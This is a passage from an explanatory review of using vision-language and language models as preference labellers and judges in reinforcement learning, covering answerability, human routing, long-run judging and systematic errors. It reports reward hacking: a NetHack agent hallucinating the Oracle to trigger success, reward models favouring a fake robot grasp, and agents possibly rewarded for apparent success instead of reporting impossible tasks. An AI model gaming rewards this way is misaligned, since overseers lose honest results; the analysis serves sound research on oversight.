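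Adding a preference for gold to the prompt roughly doubled the gold the agent collected. But wording can also change behaviour in unintended ways. In one task, the agent had to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon, and its reward combined the learned reward with the game's own reward for success. The agent instead learned to eat a hallucinogenic monster near the start and then hallucinate the Oracle, which the game counted as success. When the researchers reworded the prompt without really changing its meaning, the agent went down the dungeon as intended. The loophole was in the game's test for success, but a slight change in Llama's answers determined whether the agent used it.

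### Pairs the model can't tell apart

Discarding unanswered questions can waste most of them. When Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, ran RL-VLM-F on a drawer task with a newer model, 55.5% of the questions produced no preference. Their own method trains a small network to predict whether the model will answer, and scores each pair by

$$P(\text{the model answers}) \times \text{information gain}.$$

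With this rule, 29.6% of questions went unanswered, and the agent reached a 30% success rate after 960 questions instead of 1,640. In a simulation of the model's answers, the final success rate was 14% with random pairs, 21% with information gain alone, 70% with answerability alone and 81% with both. The model often can't answer pairs whose answers the program can't predict.

Five models given a cautious prompt averaged 92.3% accuracy on the questions they answered. When the images were at most five frames apart, the models left 76% of questions unanswered and got only 61.5% of the rest right. When the images were more than 30 frames apart, they left 28% unanswered and got 99.7% of the rest right. But both images in each pair came from the same demonstration of the task, and an agent's failed attempts may be harder to judge.

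Using a model saves human labour but not necessarily time. The model took about half a minute per question, so the 960 questions took more than eight hours, while a person at four seconds per answer would need about one hour. Wu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on three tasks, with 500 to 720 comparisons each and no human labels. Somebody still had to put the object back by hand after every run of 50 steps. The drawer task needed about 364 resets over more than five hours, whereas a person could have answered its 720 questions in 48 minutes.

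Other systems change what the model is given. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes each clip by its first, middle and last frame, which can show movement. *PRIMT* (2025) combines a vision-language model's answers about images with a language model's answers about text descriptions. *DAPPER* (2025) warns that vision-language models are often overconfident, and its prompt lets the model answer "uncertain".

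### Sending only the doubtful pairs to a person

A program can also let a model label most pairs and save human answers for the rest. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to score how well each image matches the written goal. The program adds up the scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as better. This takes less than a hundredth of a second, compared with about five seconds for a large vision-language model, but the labels are crude. Agents trained on the small model's rewards alone failed to achieve meaningful success.

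The program therefore filters the labels as RIME does, but it sends some of the doubtful ones to an "oracle", which can be a person or a large model. The oracle's answers also help retrain the small model, which improves its later labels.

*Preference VLM* (2025) describes a similar method and also tests it without any human answers. In that test, filtering the model's labels was not enough to train a good agent, because the reward model had learned from the same errors the filter was supposed to find.

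*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to written answers from language models. A language model labels every pair, and the program fits a reward model to those labels. The program sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. People relabel pairs near the bottom of the list, the program reverses the labels on the very lowest pairs, and the process repeats.

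| Method | What it compares | Reduction in labels from a person or oracle |
|---|---|---|
| *Preference VLM* | robot-arm clips | 50%, or 75% after training on a related task |
| Ghosh and colleagues | robot-arm clips | 50–80%, or 75–90% after training on a related task |
| Xu and colleagues | written answers | 93–94% |

The largest reduction on the robot tasks was from 25,000 answers to 2,500, which would save a person 25 hours at four seconds per answer. However, Ghosh and colleagues describe no human participants, so their result doesn't show how well the method works when a person makes mistakes. The baseline for both robot methods was PEBBLE, which needs many labels, although Ghosh's method also beat SURF and MRN with the same number of labels.

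### From clips to written answers and long runs

The comparison loss needed little change for language models. In 2020, Stiennon and others used comparisons to train models to write summaries, and in 2022, Ouyang and others used them to train models to follow instructions. Two answers to the same prompt replace the two clips, and the reward model gives each whole answer a single number, which replaces a clip's total reward in the loss. Neither answer has a better starting position, whereas a clip from the middle of a run can have one. The unknown constant remains and can now differ between prompts, so comparisons still don't show whether both answers are bad.

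The same loss works for transcripts of an AI agent that searches the web, edits files or runs programs. But these take longer to compare than short answers, which a person can compare in a minute or so, because a transcript may contain hundreds of steps. Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) spent 5 to 20 hours per task labelling every step of an agent's work on a computer. Choosing the better of two runs should be quicker, but the person still has to follow both. Even at one hour each, 700 comparisons, the number used for a simulated robot in 2017, would take 700 hours. The most expensive model judge in *OSWorld-Pro* cost about 80 cents per run.

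### How reliably models judge long runs

In 2025, model judges were still poor at telling whether a web agent had succeeded. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 agent runs and tested 12 model judges against those labels. Even the most precise judge was wrong about roughly 30% of the runs it passed. Two experts agreed on 89.3% of a subset of the runs.

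Newer judges do much better when they can check a run against explicit criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge that checked phone agents against written criteria agreed with people in 97.0% of cases about whether the agent had succeeded. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 for separate subgoals, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These values are somewhat inflated because the paper counts ambiguous cases as agreement.

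*OSWorld-Pro* shows which judgments remain difficult. The table gives scores for people and for the strongest judge tested, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Scores are out of 100 and weight rare and common answers equally.

| Question about each step | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
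| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model was almost as good as people at recognising what the agent had completed, but much worse at judging the steps along the way. This matters for training, because two failed runs may differ only in how much useful progress they made.

The judges in these studies assess one run at a time. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on comparisons between pairs of runs by agents that use tools. All three kinds of judge were much less accurate on long runs. A panel of models produced the reference labels, and the researchers discarded pairs that remained ambiguous, so the test may miss errors that models share. People checked 291 of the pairs, but the published kappas of 0.71 to 0.86 measure how well two people agreed with each other, not with the panel.

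### Errors that don't average out

The main objection to model-generated answers is that a model's mistakes can be systematic. Suppose people choose the better clip 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to what the clips show. The reward model will still learn which behaviour is better, because right answers outnumber wrong ones for every kind of clip. But suppose a model that is also right 90% of the time always prefers clips in which a robot hand only appears to grasp the object. The reward model will learn to reward that trick, and training the agent on that reward will make it more common. The answering model's error rate could then rise from 10% to nearly 100%, even though its judgment hasn't changed.

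People can also share such mistakes, as happened with OpenAI's grasping robot. But tendencies vary from person to person, whereas a single model's stay the same across all the questions it answers.

Models make systematic errors, but some are more dangerous than others. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested a small vision-language model on image pairs from four robot-arm tasks, showing it each pair in both orders. In every task, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. In the window task, it did so in 9,361 of 10,000 answers, so its two answers conflicted on at least 87% of the pairs. This bias wastes labels, but it averages out if the program shuffles the order of the images, because it then favours no particular behaviour.

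In the same experiments, adding RL-VLM-F's learned reward to a reward for success helped on the window task, where only 55% of labels were correct. It hindered learning on a stove task, where another model's labels were 70% correct. The tasks differ in other ways, but the result fits the objection, since the effect of label errors depends on which behaviour they favour as well as how many there are.

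Errors in judging long runs tend to favour the agent. All 12 judges in the tests by Lù and colleagues passed more runs than the experts did, and the most precise judge passed about a fifth more. In *OSWorld-Pro*, people marked 15.3% of subgoal labels as infeasible, while GPT-5.6 Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning. An agent trained on such judgments could earn reward for work that looks successful, or for persisting with something impossible instead of reporting the problem. Neither study trained an agent on the judge's answers, so neither shows how far an agent would exploit these errors.

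If the environment can detect success, a program can limit the damage by using the model's labels only as hints. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* gives the agent the true reward for success plus

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is a score learned from the comparisons, $s$ is the old state and $s'$ the new one. The agent gains when the score rises and loses when it falls again, so it can't profit from going back and forth. This leaves the best policy unchanged even if $\Phi$ is wrong. In a simulation where every label was wrong, the agent still learned to open a door. But the method can't replace comparisons for a task such as a backflip, where nothing detects success automatically.

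### Checking against a small human sample

Supporters of model-generated answers can reply that people need only check a small sample of them. This works well for large, common biases. A few hundred labelled steps would probably reveal the gap between 15% and 5% in feasibility judgments. Checking is also quick for short clips, since a person can answer 100 questions in about seven minutes.

Rare errors are harder to catch. *iPrefBench* compared its judge with people on 100 runs and found 97% agreement, or about three disagreements. With so few, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. If a misleading behaviour occurs in one run out of 100, a random sample of 100 runs has a 37% chance of missing it. After further training, that behaviour may occur in most runs, so people have to keep checking the agent's latest behaviour. For long runs, these checks take up much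 of the time the judge was meant to save, because watching 100 one-hour runs takes 100 hours each time.

A human check can also miss the judge's errors if people see only what the judge saw. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs without knowing the judge's verdicts, using the same information as the judge. This makes the comparison fair, but both could mistake a failed run for a successful one if that information made it look successful. At least some checks therefore need better evidence, such as a second camera angle or the files the agent changed.

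Mixed schemes have the same weakness as RIME's filter. They send people the pairs on which the model's label and the reward model disagree, so a mistake that the model makes consistently may never reach a person. Xu and colleagues do ask people about some of the labels in which the program is most confident, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) offers a theory of how to use a limited number of human comparisons to correct biased labels from a model. A simpler precaution is to choose some of the human questions at random from all the pairs, including those on which the program is confident. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, choosing all the questions at random worked less well than asking only about doubtful pairs, so this precaution reduces the savings.
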